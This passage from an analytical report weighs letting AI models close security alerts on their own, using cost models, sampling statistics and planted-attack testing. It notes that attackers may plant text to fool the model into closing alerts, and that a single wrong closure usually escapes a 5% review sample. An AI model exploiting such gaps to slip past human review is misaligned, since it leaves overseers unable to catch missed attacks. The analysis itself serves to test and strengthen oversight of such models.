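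Even so, a few hundred dollars is little to pay to prevent a missed attack that would cost 100,000 dollars. But that price depends on how often attacks occur, and the simulated company, which has 200 employees, faces about 48 a day. If attacks become rarer while the number of harmless alerts stays the same, preventing each missed attack costs more. The cost is now 128 dollars, and it would reach 100,000 dollars if attacks were about 780 times rarer, or roughly one every 16 days. A company with fewer attacks than that would on average lose less by letting Gemini 4 close alerts within these limits. If a missed attack costs a million dollars, the threshold is about one attack every 160 days.

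This favours a gated model for many ordinary companies, at least against attackers who don't adapt to it. But the model saves little time. Reading the extra 14.2 false positives takes under two hours a day, because the detection code has already removed most of the noise. A company with detection this good can probably keep every alert open. A company with much worse detection would save more hours, but it would also have fewer overlapping alerts to make up for the model's mistakes.

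### Checking a sample of closures

A SOC that lets a model close alerts can have analysts review some of the closures. The blog tianpan.co recommends checking a monthly sample to find what percentage an analyst would also have closed from the raw evidence. It treats a drop in that percentage as an early sign of missed attacks.

A sample of 100 is too small for this if attacks are rare. In the SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, the model closes three attacks a day, or one closure in about 300. A random sample of 100 has a 71% chance of containing none of them. A useful approximation is that if n checks find no attack, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that closures meet the break-even condition therefore takes

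```
for 1 in 12,500:  37,500 reviews without an attack  ≈ 5,000 hours
for 1 in 1,250:    3,750 reviews without an attack  ≈   500 hours
```

Testing with planted attacks is much faster, because each one checks whether the model wrongly closes an attack alert. In that SOC, the model may close at most 0.7% of attack alerts when q = 1, and about 420 planted attacks without a wrong closure would be enough to show that it meets this limit. The result holds only for the kinds of attack planted, so these should include new types and text written by people trying to fool that particular model. The SOC should repeat the test whenever the model or its prompt changes.

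Random review is still useful for finding repeated mistakes. If analysts check 5% of closures and an attacker uses the same cover story on 20 alerts, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. An attacker who needs only one closure has a 95% chance of escaping the sample. Fixed code should choose the sample so that the model can't influence it, and reviewers should assess each alert before seeing the model's verdict. If they find a wrong closure, the SOC should reopen similar alerts and suspend the model's permission to close alerts in that category.

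### The dispute over autonomous closure

The best argument for letting models close alerts is that many alerts would otherwise go uninvestigated. According to SentinelOne's announcement, reported by Help Net Security, Purple AI investigates nearly three times as many alerts as analysts reach by hand, and it investigated more than 5,000 critical ones in a single weekend. The company says customers can trace and override every action. These are a vendor's figures, but the basic point is sound, because even a model that misses a third of attacks finds more of them than leaving the alerts unread would.

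An escalate-only model can investigate just as many alerts, though, and raise the ones that look dangerous. Letting the model close alerts shortens the queue and frees analysts' time, but it doesn't help the model find attacks. The case for allowing it therefore depends on how analysts use that time.

Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an opinion piece promoting the vendor Exaforce, describes how some teams widen a model's authority. At first, the model only investigates and recommends. As it builds a record of correct conclusions on a category of alerts, the teams let it act alone on that category, while people keep the most serious decisions. One customer reportedly cut its average investigation time by 95% and saved the work of more than six full-time employees. The piece advises buyers to ask whether the system pauses or carries on when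 data is missing. The results on empty searches strongly support asking this.

CrowdStrike takes a similar position, which it calls "bounded autonomy", in which the customer's team decides when automated actions may happen. The company says its triage agent was over 98% accurate when judged against the decisions of its own analysts. Like the share of correct closures, this figure is weak evidence about missed attacks. If a queue of 1,000 alerts contained ten attacks, a model could close all ten and still be 99% accurate.

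Speed is another argument for autonomy. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues thought acting too late was riskier than reaching a wrong verdict, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. This reasoning works for locking accounts but not for closing alerts, because nobody complains when an alert is missing.

Canale's simulation of automatic responses compared having people review every alert with letting a model isolate machines and close alerts by itself. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, typically within 29 minutes. With the model acting by itself, containment typically took 9 minutes, but the system contained only 17 attacks. Reviews fell from 76 a day to 6, and 2 of the system's 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. A SOC could keep some of the speed by automating a few easily reversed responses while leaving closures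 to people.

The researchers who built these systems are more cautious than the vendors. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts rather than a way to decide without them, even though it had by far the lowest error rate in their tests. They recommend human review for high-impact decisions and warn that attackers may influence the evidence. Pandey and Bhujang would keep the model's output advisory for high-severity detections. Canale accepts closure by a model only for alerts that a fixed policy has specified in advance.

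tianpan.co also allows some automatic closures while arguing that the model should generally inform human judgement. The blog warns against a single confidence cutoff and reserves independent action for cases with at least 90% confidence and a low impact. Its examples are duplicates of alerts that somebody has already investigated and scans from a documented scanner. Fixed code can check both of these, so a SOC could get much of this benefit without giving the model permission to close anything.

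Both sides would keep people in charge of the most serious decisions. They disagree mainly about how much a good record with routine alerts proves. A record from ordinary operations contains few attacks, omits any the model missed when it closed an alert and nobody noticed, and mostly dates from before any attacker had studied the model. Vendors could make a much stronger case by publishing how many alerts from planted attacks their products close, including attacks by people who know how the product works.
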